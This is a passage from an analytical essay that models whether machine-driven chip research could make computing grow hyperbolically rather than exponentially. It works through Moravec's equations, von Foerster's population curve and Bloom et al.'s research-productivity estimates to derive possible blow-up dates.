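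So if raw operations were what mattered, chip design should already have sped up enormously. But price-performance still takes 1.7 years to double, not much less than the two years that Moore forecast for transistors in 1975. I think this mostly shows that operations are no substitute for skill, though it can also be read as evidence against the whole approach. One H100 has a higher peak speed than Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, but it cannot do an engineer's job on its own. Carlsmith estimated only how much hardware would be enough given the right software.

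The error could also go the other way. A language model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, a fragment of a word. At ten tokens per second, it needs 2 × 10¹² operations per second, a five-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure. If a model of that size could do all of an engineer's work, the chips of 2026 could in principle run about 30 billion copies, nearly four for every person alive. In practice there would be far fewer, because the chips also spend time moving data in and out of memory. Once machines can do the job, the calculation should use the cost of running them instead of the brain estimate.

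A data centre can also run all the time, whereas a person with a full-time job works less than a quarter of the hours in a year. The extra hours are equivalent to about two doublings of computing power, enough to make up for running at a quarter of peak speed.

Finally, only some of the world's AI chips are available for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or chose which posts and advertisements to show people. Even at the leading developers, research competes with paying customers for chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

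People also have other work to do, so the comparison with the whole population would be fair if machines and people spent the same share of their time on research. But if research is worth more than what customers pay, the owner of a data centre can switch it to research much faster than a country can train engineers. Chip research would not need a large share of the machines' time. One per cent of the 2026 stock has the raw computing power of about 600,000 brains at 10¹⁵, or 1,500 of Bostrom's design teams.

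## The equations that separate exponential from hyperbolic growth

In February 1999, five months after the Vinge debate, Hans Moravec wrote equations for the loop in which more computing produces more research and research improves computing. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) uses V for the speed and memory of computers and W for "world knowledge", in units that eliminate all the constants.

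He began by assuming that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) means e, about 2.718, to the power W. Moravec had in mind independent innovations, such as an algorithm that needs half the operations, a processor layout that gets twice the computation from the same number of gates (the basic circuits of a chip), and a type of circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together these improve computing eightfold, because their effects multiply rather than add.

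What happens next depends on who adds to W.

| Who does the research | How fast knowledge grows | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | dW/dt = 1 | V = exp(t) |
| Computers alone | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t |
| People and computers | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1) |

A constant number of people working at a steady pace add to knowledge at a steady rate, which makes computing power grow exponentially. If computers do all the research, they add to knowledge in proportion to their power, and that power grows without limit as time t approaches 0. Computing power is ¼ at t = −4, ½ at t = −2 and 1 at t = −1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Moravec notes that people might mistake this curve for an exponential around t = −1.

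He thought the most realistic case was the mixed one, in which people keep working at the same pace and computers gradually overtake them. If people alone would double computing power every two years, the time left before the blow-up date depends only on how much the machines already contribute.

| Machines' contribution (people = 1) | Growth rate (people alone = 1) | Time until blow-up |
|---|---|---|
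| 0.01 | 1.01 | 13.3 years |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 10 | 11 | 100 days |
| 100 | 101 | 10 days |

In the model, the blow-up is less than seven years away when machines contribute a tenth as much as people. But growth at that point is only 10% faster than before, with a doubling time of 22 months instead of 24. Such a small change would be hard to notice in the price-performance of AI chips, which rises in jumps from one generation to the next.

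Computing power is also barely ahead of the old trend for most of this time. It is always 1 + V times what people alone would have achieved, so at parity, when machines contribute as much as people, it is just one doubling ahead. People alone would have brought V to 1 exactly at t = 0, so a forecaster who extends the old trend to predict parity gets the date of the blow-up, two years after parity actually occurs.

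In the model, machines contribute to research in proportion to their computing power, with no threshold they must reach first. A computer with a millionth of the power needed for parity does a millionth of the work that people do. If machines in fact contribute little until they are nearly as able as human researchers, growth stays at the old rate for longer and then changes more abruptly than in the table.

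### How little feedback is enough

Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing body of knowledge may take more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions, such as V = exp(√W), and found that the blow-up remained. It disappeared only when he weakened the assumption to V = W, which gave exponential growth.

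His next model assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, which makes total computing power V = W². He was surprised that the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date, even with diminishing returns in place of the exponential effect of knowledge.

When computers do all the research, each new unit of knowledge takes about 1/V units of time. If V = W, successive units take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The total grows slowly but without limit, so infinite knowledge would take forever. If V = W², they take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. That total never exceeds 1.65, so knowledge would become infinite in a finite time.

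In 1999 Moravec could not find where between V = W and V = W² the blow-up first appears. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, has the answer, which is that it appears at once. He wrote the power as (n + 1)/n, a number slightly above 1 when n is large, and solved the equation for a quantity x that starts at 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

x = (n/(n − t))^n

The solution becomes infinite at t = n for every finite n. When n = 1, the exponent is 2 and this happens at t = 1, and when n = 100, the exponent is 1.01 and it happens at t = 100. The blow-up comes later as n rises, and in the limit the curve becomes an ordinary exponential.

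A late blow-up date can be irrelevant in practice, however. By t = 100, an ordinary exponential starting at the same rate would have grown by a factor of about 10⁴³. Something else would have stopped both curves long before anyone could tell that the one with the power of 1.01 was going to infinity.

### The blow-up formula

Moravec's result is a special case of a rule that covers any starting rate and any strength of feedback. Let x be performance relative to its starting level, so that x = 1 at the start, and let g₀ be the growth rate at that moment. The feedback exponent ε is the power to which performance raises its own growth rate:

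growth rate = g₀ x^ε

With ε = 0 the growth rate never changes. With ε = 1 it doubles whenever performance doubles. The time to any given gain follows in three steps:

1. The growth rate is dx/dt divided by x, so dx/dt = g₀ x^(1+ε).
2. A tiny increase dx therefore takes the time dx/(g₀ x^(1+ε)).
3. Adding up these times from x = 1 to x = M gives the time for an M-fold gain, which is (1 − M^(−ε))/(ε g₀).

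If ε is above zero, M^(−ε) shrinks towards zero as M grows, and the time approaches the blow-up date, 1/(ε g₀). Moravec's n is 1/ε, and his case of computers alone with V = exp(W) has ε = 1.

A doubling time of two years means g₀ = 0.347 per year (ln 2 divided by 2). With ε = 1, the blow-up comes after about 2.9 years, compared with four years in Yudkowsky's stepwise series. The difference arises because his designers work at the old speed until a doubling is complete, whereas designers in the continuous equation benefit from every small improvement immediately. Their first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of two, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in his series. Real engineers get new chips a generation at a time, so the stepwise version is more realistic in this respect.

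| Feedback exponent ε | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 years | 39.9 years | never |
| 0.1 | 14.4 years | 21.6 years | 28.9 years |
| 0.25 | 9.5 years | 11.2 years | 11.5 years |
| 0.5 | 5.6 years | 5.8 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

The blow-up date is a good guide to when a large gain would arrive only when feedback is strong, because nearly all of the growth then comes just before the blow-up. At ε = 0.1, where feedback is weak, the blow-up is almost 29 years away, but a thousandfold gain takes half that time, which is only five and a half years less than it would take with no feedback at all.

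The exponent also determines how much the work per doubling grows, if the amount of research done in a year rises in proportion to performance. Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If each takes 50% more work than the last, ε is 0.415 and the blow-up comes after about seven years. If the work doubles each time, ε is zero. If the work rises by a factor of 2.8 each time, ε is −0.5, there is no blow-up, and the same formula gives 177 years for a thousandfold gain.

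Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes the same law with a single power, φ = 1 + ε. He quotes economists who accept only φ = 1. They reject higher values because knowledge would become infinite in finite time, and lower values because knowledge would have had to start from nothing at some date in the past. Sandberg thinks this standard is too strict. Equations for gravity also produce infinities, and physicists treat these as the limit of the theory's range but still use the theory elsewhere. A growth model that reaches infinity in 2050 could still be accurate until 2045. This seems right, so the impossibility of infinite knowledge isn't enough to establish that growth is exponential.

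In a toy model posted on LessWrong by a theorist called Aaron, a system's intelligence determines how fast it does research, and its accumulated research determines its intelligence. If intelligence is proportional to accumulated research, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the cube root of accumulated research, intelligence rises only with the square root of time. Commenting on the model, Paul Christiano called the exponential case "a knife-edge phenomenon", since the slightest change in the returns to research makes growth faster or slower than exponential.

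He is mathematically correct, because growth is exponential only when ε is exactly zero. In practice, growth can stay close to exponential for decades when ε is slightly above zero. At ε = 0.01, the blow-up is nearly 289 years away, and a thousandfold gain takes 19.3 years, compared with 19.9 years under exponential growth.

Christiano's other point, which matters more for computing, is that Aaron's system cannot buy hardware. In ordinary economic models, output depends on both equipment and technology, and some of the output goes into more equipment. With fixed technology, this reinvestment alone produces exponential growth. If research improves the technology even slowly, each machine yields more, the stock of machines grows faster, and growth becomes hyperbolic. Growth can therefore be hyperbolic even when returns to research diminish sharply, as in Moravec's case of V = W². But Christiano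 thinks the process might take years rather than weeks, because somebody has to build the machines.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Ray Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge, and included several versions in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He started with the weak relationship, V proportional to W. If knowledge also grows in proportion to computing power, growth is exponential. Kurzweil thought growth had actually been faster, so he added the resources that society spends on computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially by themselves. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to N, and since N is exponential, growth is double-exponential.

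Sandberg questions the assumption that the resources, N, grow by themselves. Better computers presumably make the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. If knowledge has any such positive effect on N, the equations reach infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil's curve stays finite only because he left out this feedback, which his own account of technology suggests.

Kurzweil had a different argument for the same curve. Sandberg quotes him as saying that it is hard to justify on theoretical grounds a rate of increase equal to knowledge raised to a power above 1. He could justify a logarithm, though. If the number of people on the Internet doubles, its value to each of them rises, but it does not double. Kurzweil took the value to each user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, and applied this to knowledge:

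dW/dt = W + W log(W)

The growth rate is then 1 + log(W), which rises by the same amount each time knowledge doubles. In his 2003 note, Moravec solved the equation and got W = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential that stays finite at every date. When he squared the logarithm, W again reached infinity in finite time.

The analogy with the Internet is weak support, because the value of a network to its users and the speed of research discoveries are different things, and Kurzweil gives no evidence that they follow the same formula. His main reason for ruling out anything faster than a double exponential is that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy. But those limits also rule out a double exponential, or even an ordinary exponential, that continues forever. They restrict how far growth can go and have no bearing on which curve it follows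 on the way.

Double exponential growth can be faster than hyperbolic growth. If computing power initially doubles every two years, double exponential growth would raise it a thousandfold in six years and a millionfold in less than eight. Hyperbolic growth with ε = 0.25 would take over 11 years for a millionfold gain, and would overtake the double exponential only after both had grown by a factor of about 10²³. For any gain that matters here, the strength of the feedback is more important than whether the formula reaches infinity in finite time.

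In principle, the two curves can be told apart by how their doubling times shrink. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time left, so the doubling time falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up date. In double-exponential growth, it falls by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero. Kurzweil supported his double exponential by citing doubling times for computing power of three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle of the century, and one year by 2005. These fall along a straight line, so if anything they suggest a hyperbola that blows up around 2055. In a double exponential, a doubling time that fell from three years to two would next have fallen to one year and four months.

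Three rounded numbers are not enough to decide this. Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the century's actual machines, and it implies doubling times of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and less than 11 months in 2025. But performance per dollar spent on AI chips took about 1.7 years to double between 2023 and 2025. Neither curve has fit the data well since he published it.

### A hyperbola that fitted for centuries

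The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbola to data used world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 population estimates covering the previous two thousand years. They fitted the equation dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k) to these estimates, where N is the population and k is the feedback exponent. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* gives the best value of k as about 1. On the fitted curve, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the blow-up date, which von Foerster put at 13 November 2026.

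That date has passed. Researchers marked it with a conference in Vienna on the end of the world, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). One year before the date, the population on the curve was about 179 billion, while the actual population is around 8.3 billion.

Von Foerster was partly joking. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite, and the date he gave was his own 115th birthday. But his curve fit the population data well, and it continued to do so for a surprisingly long time. Willms notes that in 1994, about halfway to that date, the population was still slightly ahead of the curve.

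By then the mechanism behind the curve had been failing for thirty years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), says that the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the early 1960s and that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The curve required the growth rate to double between 1960 and 1993. The rate fell instead, and the total kept up only because the population grew faster than the curve in the 1960s. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have thought the equation was working, though the growth rate could have shown them decades earlier that it was going wrong. For computing too, a shrinking doubling time is better evidence of hyperbolic growth than a total that happens to lie on a hyperbola.

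The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* that the acceleration had to end because it came mostly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children died, there was little left to gain, and biology limits how many children a woman can have. The economist Javier Birchenall says in the same article that von Foerster mistakenly treated a temporary demographic change as a timeless law.

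The hyperbolic period was also shorter than von Foerster thought. Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* uses data beginning in 10,000 BCE and finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, and then gradually faster than exponentially. Its growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. On von Foerster's curve, population rose about fivefold between 1700 and 1960, which is little more than two doublings, while a thousandfold gain in computing takes ten.

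### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Michael Kremer's model of 1993 explains why population might have grown hyperbolically in the first place. As Sandberg sets it out, it has three parts:

- Larger populations have more people with good ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.
- Better technology produces more food and other goods.
- Income per person stays at subsistence level, because the population grows until it has used up the gain.

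The growth rate of the population is then proportional to the population itself, which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1. The loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, and that has largely stopped. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

Machines could restore the feedback from output to the number of researchers. If chips can do research, a company with more money can buy more of them, which adds researchers without requiring the human population to grow. This is the strongest reason to take the population record seriously as a precedent for machines, but the precedent applies only if machines can replace the people who have the ideas.

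Robin Hanson instead fitted estimates of world economic output over the past two million years with a small number of exponentials, each with its own constant doubling time. Sandberg gives the doubling times as 224,000 years for the hunting era, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. A hyperbola fitted the same data less well. On this reading, growth stays at one rate for a very long time and then jumps to a much higher one when a new technology changes how the economy works.

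A series of ever faster exponentials looks much like a hyperbola, but the two patterns lead to different expectations about machines. In a 1998 message, Hanson suggested that growth is limited by how fast the labour force can grow, and that AI would remove this limit. Growth would then be limited by how fast labour becomes more productive, which might be the rate at which hardware improves. The result would be another exponential, faster than the present one.

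Hanson called this trend the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity and gave it "substantial credence", but said it left a lot of uncertainty. Finney, summarising Hanson's figures, thought they pointed to a doubling time of two years, about a third of the present one. Yet the economy's growth rate rose almost 250-fold in the jump from hunting to farming and more than 140-fold in the jump from farming to industry. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of nine to sixteen days. Hanson was right to be careful, because two past jumps are not enough to choose between these estimates.

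### Felten's objection

In his first post on the CITP blog, Ed Felten argued that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially and that he knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity. In his next post, he treated faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out and moved on to ordinary exponential growth.

Moravec's equations provide a theoretical basis for hyperbolic growth. If the growth rate of computing rises as any positive power ε of computing, however small, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Felten can reasonably answer that an equation is not evidence and that nobody has shown ε to be positive. But he cannot settle the size of ε by observing that most things grow more slowly. Population growth is a counterexample to his general claim, although a modest one because it lasted so few doublings.

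Felten makes a better argument in his second post, which also appeared on Princeton CITP's blog. He asks what would happen if designing machines were like computer chess, where ratings rose in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches roughly T log(T) at time T, which is barely faster than straight-line growth. He admits that nobody can know whether machine design works this way, but having studied how much more a program can achieve with more computing power, he finds it very plausible.

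The equation is correct, but its meaning depends on which quantity is called "intelligence". Aaron's toy model includes the same case, with the roles of the quantities changed. After a million steps, accumulated research has reached about 15 million, while the system's intelligence, which Aaron defines as the logarithm of research, is still below 17. Felten would call the accumulated research "intelligence". Computing power is not ambiguous in this way, because operations per second have a fixed meaning.

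Felten's equation conflicts with the history of chips when it is applied to computing power. It implies that designers whose ability stayed the same would add the same number of operations per second every year, so growth would be linear. But Felten says that computing capacity has grown by 60% a year for about fifty years, under human designers whose brains did not change. The number of engineers also rose, which explains part of the growth, but it would explain all of it only if their combined output had also risen by about 60% a year.

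It makes more sense to keep Felten's assumption about ability and drop the one about what ability achieves. Suppose designers improve by a fixed amount every time computing doubles, as chess programs did, and designers of a given ability raise computing by a fixed percentage each year, as in Moravec's case of people alone. The growth rate is then 1 + log(x), where x is computing power. This is Kurzweil's equation, and its solution is a double exponential. So the sharply diminishing returns Felten saw in chess are compatible with growth much faster than exponential.

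Growth may not be faster than exponential, because a designer of fixed ability may not be able to sustain a fixed percentage improvement. Suppose each doubling of computing power also makes the next improvement 10% harder. The growth rate is then (1 + log(x)) divided by about x^0.14. This rate rises at first, peaking at just over three times its starting value once computing power has grown around 500-fold. It then falls, and growth eventually becomes slower than exponential.

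## How much research each hardware doubling takes

Calculating a date from the blow-up formula requires a value for the feedback exponent ε. For chips, the best evidence for that value comes from economists who study how much research an industry needs to keep improving at a steady rate.

### The idea-production equation

Many economists describe research with a single equation. Let A be performance, here the computing that a dollar buys, and let S be research input:

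growth rate of A = c S^λ A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 1, twice the research produces twice the growth. If λ = 0.5, it produces only 41% more growth, because many of the additional researchers work on the same things as the others. The exponent β (beta) accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0, a given amount of research always yields the same percentage improvement. If β = 1, the improvement from that amount of research halves every time performance doubles.

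Solomonoff's second equation is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0, which means that researchers in his model never duplicate one another's work and new ideas never become harder to find.

Returns to research, r, follow from the equation in three steps:

1. If A grows at a constant rate, S^λ A^(−β) must also be constant.
2. The growth of S multiplied by λ must therefore equal the growth of A multiplied by β.
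3. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r = λ/β, the number of doublings of performance per doubling of research input.

If machines do all the research and their owners spend the same amount on them every year, doubling computing per dollar doubles the research they buy, so S rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with A in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so ε = λ − β. This is positive only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is larger than 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate falls over time.

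Yudkowsky compared this threshold to the one in a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of neutrons that result from one neutron's fissions. In the first pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a constant k above 1 makes the number of neutrons grow exponentially, whereas a constant r above 1 makes the doubling time shrink.

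### The research behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption, shared by Solomonoff and many models of economic growth, that β is zero. Moore's law was one of their main cases.

They measured research output by the number of transistors on a chip, which they took to have doubled every two years since 1971. That is growth of 35% a year compounded continuously, or 41% compounded annually. To measure research input, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment worldwide, then divided the total by the average income of highly educated workers. The result is an "effective number of researchers", meaning how many people the money could have hired, although some of it went on equipment and materials.

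This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If β were zero, chips would have been improving 18 times as fast by 2014, with a doubling time of less than seven weeks. The doubling time stayed at two years, so research productivity, the growth per researcher, fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year. Hanson asked for figures like these in 1998, when he doubted that twice as many researchers would halve the doubling time.

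The same figures give a high r of roughly 5, since density grew by about 35% a year while research input grew by about 7%. If λ = 1, then β = 0.2 and ε = 0.8. With a starting growth rate of 0.347 a year, the blow-up comes after 1/(0.8 × 0.347), or about 3.6 years. If λ = 0.5, then β must be 0.1 to give the same r, so ε is 0.4 and the blow-up comes after about 7.2 years.

Both dates count from the moment when machines do as much chip research as people do now and people no longer contribute. They also depend on the assumption that cheaper computing raises every research input equally, including laboratory equipment.

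Solomonoff's equation therefore fails the test, but his conclusion still holds with a later date. With β = 0.2 in his second equation and spending of R = 0.1, the infinity point comes after about 14.6 years instead of 11.

### Harder ideas and faster growth

Computing hardware is a candidate for hyperbolic growth even though its research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That fall was spread over more than 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the last.

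In Yudkowsky's series, doubling times shrink as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. If each takes 15% more work, the doublings take 2 years, then 1.15 years, then 8 months, and the whole series takes 4.7 years, compared with 4 years if every doubling takes the same work. After 20 doublings, the next one needs about 15 times as much research as the first, but the machines do research a million times as fast.

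When people do the research, the same 15% has the opposite effect, because the number of researchers does not rise with chip performance. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, each doubling would have taken 15% longer than the last, and after ten doublings the doubling time would have been nearly eight years. The Soft Machines blog post about the findings, *Eroom's law strikes again*, calls the growth in research effort unsustainable and says it must explain much of the recent slowdown in computing. This is plausible for a human industry, but machines would remove the constraint if they could do the work.

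Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, found the result unsurprising. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling meant reaching 64 million times the original density. That doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first, which the comment did not consider much.

Chips are also unusual. Bloom and colleagues calculate β for several other fields, assuming λ = 1:

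| Field | β | r (1/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of individual firms, over three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.2 |

Feedback depends on how much harder research gets with each doubling of performance. Per doubling, research productivity fell less in chips than in any other field in the study, except cotton by one of two measures of yield, which showed research becoming more productive. Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the whole economy, by about 7% compared with 5%, but chips also improved by 35% a year, while the economy's productivity grew by only about 1.5%.

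The table also shows that the results for hardware don't generalise to every technology. For corn, r is less than 1, so even if better corn increased research capacity, as better hardware does when machines do the research, the increase would be too small to supply the growing amount of research that further improvements require.

### What counts as an idea

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, argues that the 18-fold fall in research productivity depends on how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea improves chips by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the industry produced over a million times as many ideas a year in 2014 as in 1971 with 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

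This is a good objection to the paper's title, but it doesn't affect r, which compares two growth rates and doesn't depend on how an idea is defined. The equation predicts both results. With λ = 1, the percentage gain per researcher falls as A^(−0.2), while the number of transistors added per researcher rises as A^0.8. If A increases a millionfold, the first falls about 16-fold and the second rises about 63,000-fold.

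Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition for convenience, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

### Bostrom's assumption of constant effort

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expresses an AI system's rate of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of improvement takes.

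Bostrom supposes that the system doubles in capacity every 18 months under "roughly constant" design effort, about in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If so, recalcitrance must fall in inverse proportion to capacity, since the same effort adds capacity twice as fast after each doubling. He then lets the system contribute design effort in proportion to its own capacity. The system now doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Moravec's mixed case gives the same figures if it starts at parity and the old doubling time is 18 months.

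In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption of constant effort. He points to the 18-fold rise in research and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and better fishermen can't change this because it is a fact about the pond. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

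Thorstad is right that the effort per doubling was not constant, and Bostrom should not have assumed it was. But Thorstad's conclusion about recalcitrance doesn't follow, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement, and the 18-fold rise is in the effort per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added over a million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per transistor fell about 64,000-fold. Recalcitrance therefore fell almost as quickly as Bostrom assumed, with an exponent of about 0.8 instead of 1.

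Correcting Bostrom's model with β = 0.2, and leaving everything else as before, delays the point at which the system reaches infinity only from 18 months to about 23. Duplicated effort matters more than the error Thorstad found. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the system takes nearly five years. Small declines add up over many rounds, but the research input also grows, doubling each time the difficulty rises by 15%.

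Thorstad has a better argument about intelligence, which resembles Felten's about chess. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing also brought only linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If chip design followed this pattern too, research input would rise only with the logarithm of A, and growth would again speed up for a while and then slow down. With β = 0.2, the growth rate would peak at a little over twice its starting value when computing had grown about 55-fold, and return to that value when computing had grown roughly 600,000-fold.

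This calculation applies to a single mind that improves as it gets more computing power. Running more copies of the mind avoids the limit of logarithmic gains, because twice the computing power runs twice as many researchers of the same ability. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against an intelligence explosion, his main target, than against faster growth in computing power.

### Estimates based on price-performance

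Price-performance, not the number of transistors on a chip, determines how many machine researchers a fixed budget can run. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm finds that price declines have slowed for memory chips, for chips that contract manufacturers make to order, and for Intel processors.

Tom Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy models how quickly AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. He estimated the returns to hardware research directly from price-performance and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on this research has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. Cumulative spending is a natural measure because, in the solution to the idea-production equation, performance is a power of all the research done so far, with exponent r when λ = 1.

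Davidson's estimate agrees with the figure from transistor counts, even though he used a different measure of performance. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, lets users set the returns to research investment.

The growth rate at the start is lower, however. Davidson estimated that cumulative spending had recently grown by only about 5% a year, which implies that price-performance doubles every 2.8 years. His full *Takeoff speeds report* cites an earlier forecast that used 2.5 years. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, r = 5 and λ = 1, the blow-up comes about 4.5 years after machines take over the research, or about nine years after if λ = 0.5.

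If progress slowed much more, so that price-performance took five years to double while research input kept growing at 6.8% a year, r would be about 2 and the blow-up would come after 14 years. If price-performance took ten years to double, it would grow only about as fast as research input, and there would be no blow-up. Over the past few years, the price-performance of chips has doubled every 1.7 years, much faster than in either case.

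### Which firms count

The choice of firms changes the estimate of research effort by more than a factor of 40. Most large chip companies also do research that has nothing to do with transistor density. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation, counting research in several ways. Their "narrow" counts scale each firm's research by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. The "broad" count includes all research spending by specialised chip firms and adjusts only the conglomerates. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that focus on other kinds of chip.

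| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r | Blow-up, λ = 1 | Blow-up, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 7.2 | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| Narrow, less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 6.2 | 3.4 years | 6.9 years |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.1 | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Broad, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 2.5 | 4.7 years | 9.5 years |

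The last row is not a serious estimate for the industry, since Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. But even this count leaves r well above 1. For r to equal 1, research effort would have had to grow as fast as the chips did, about three-million-fold in 43 years.

Guzey and colleagues adjust the narrow count downward. They suppose that half of semiconductor research now serves other products, that the average researcher is a quarter as productive as before because talent moved to software, and that older companies waste half of their researchers' efforts. Under these assumptions, ideas for better chips have become twice as easy to find. They offer this only as an exercise, and think it extremely unlikely that the effort per doubling stayed constant. Still, the less the effort per doubling has really risen, the stronger the case for hyperbolic growth. If it had not risen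 at all, β would be zero and, with λ = 1, the blow-up would come after 2.9 years.

### Equipment and the size of the jump

A more serious problem is that the historical figures for research spending combine engineers' thinking time and equipment, such as test chips, microscopes and production tools, into one input. Machines that replace the engineers increase the amount of thinking, but not necessarily the amount of equipment.

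Suppose that doubling the thinking with the same equipment raises research input by 41% instead of 100%. With λ = 1, ε falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the blow-up comes after 9.6 years instead of 3.6. With λ = 0.5, the blow-up comes after 19 years instead of 7.2. Each doubling of performance takes about 15% more research, so there is a blow-up only if doubling the thinking raises research input by more than that 15%.

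Equipment could also limit how much AI speeds up hardware research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI with no additional equipment could speed it up about 100-fold. If research input stopped growing at 100 times its starting level, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, growth would slow down again and never reach infinity. But this limit would matter little for the first thousandfold gain, which would still take only 3.7 years. A millionfold gain would take 5.4 years. Neither figure includes factory delays.

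The biggest weakness of the inference is that it extrapolates far beyond the data. Research effort took 43 years to rise 18-fold, doubling about every ten years. In the calculation with λ = 1, machine research passes 18 times its starting level after three and a quarter years, and a thousand times its starting level about four months later. Nobody has observed a chip industry with a thousand times as much research, or one in which research doubled within a few weeks.

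We can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, so many pairs of values fit the history equally well. For example, λ = 1 with β = 0.2 gives a blow-up after 3.6 years, while λ = 0.1 with β = 0.02 gives one after 36 years. The evidence that r exceeds 1 is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for a blow-up date within a decade is much weaker.

Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main results and λ = 0.75 as a check. They note that economists disagree on the value and that λ may be lower in the short run. Doubling research within a single year would duplicate a lot of work and draw in less talented people, whereas an industry that grows gradually can adapt. Davidson also doubts that hardware research could make productive use of a sudden doubling of its budget. Copies of one machine researcher would all be equally talented, so adding more would not lower the average, but they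 might be more likely than people to have the same ideas. Making designers faster instead of adding more of them would avoid most of the duplication.

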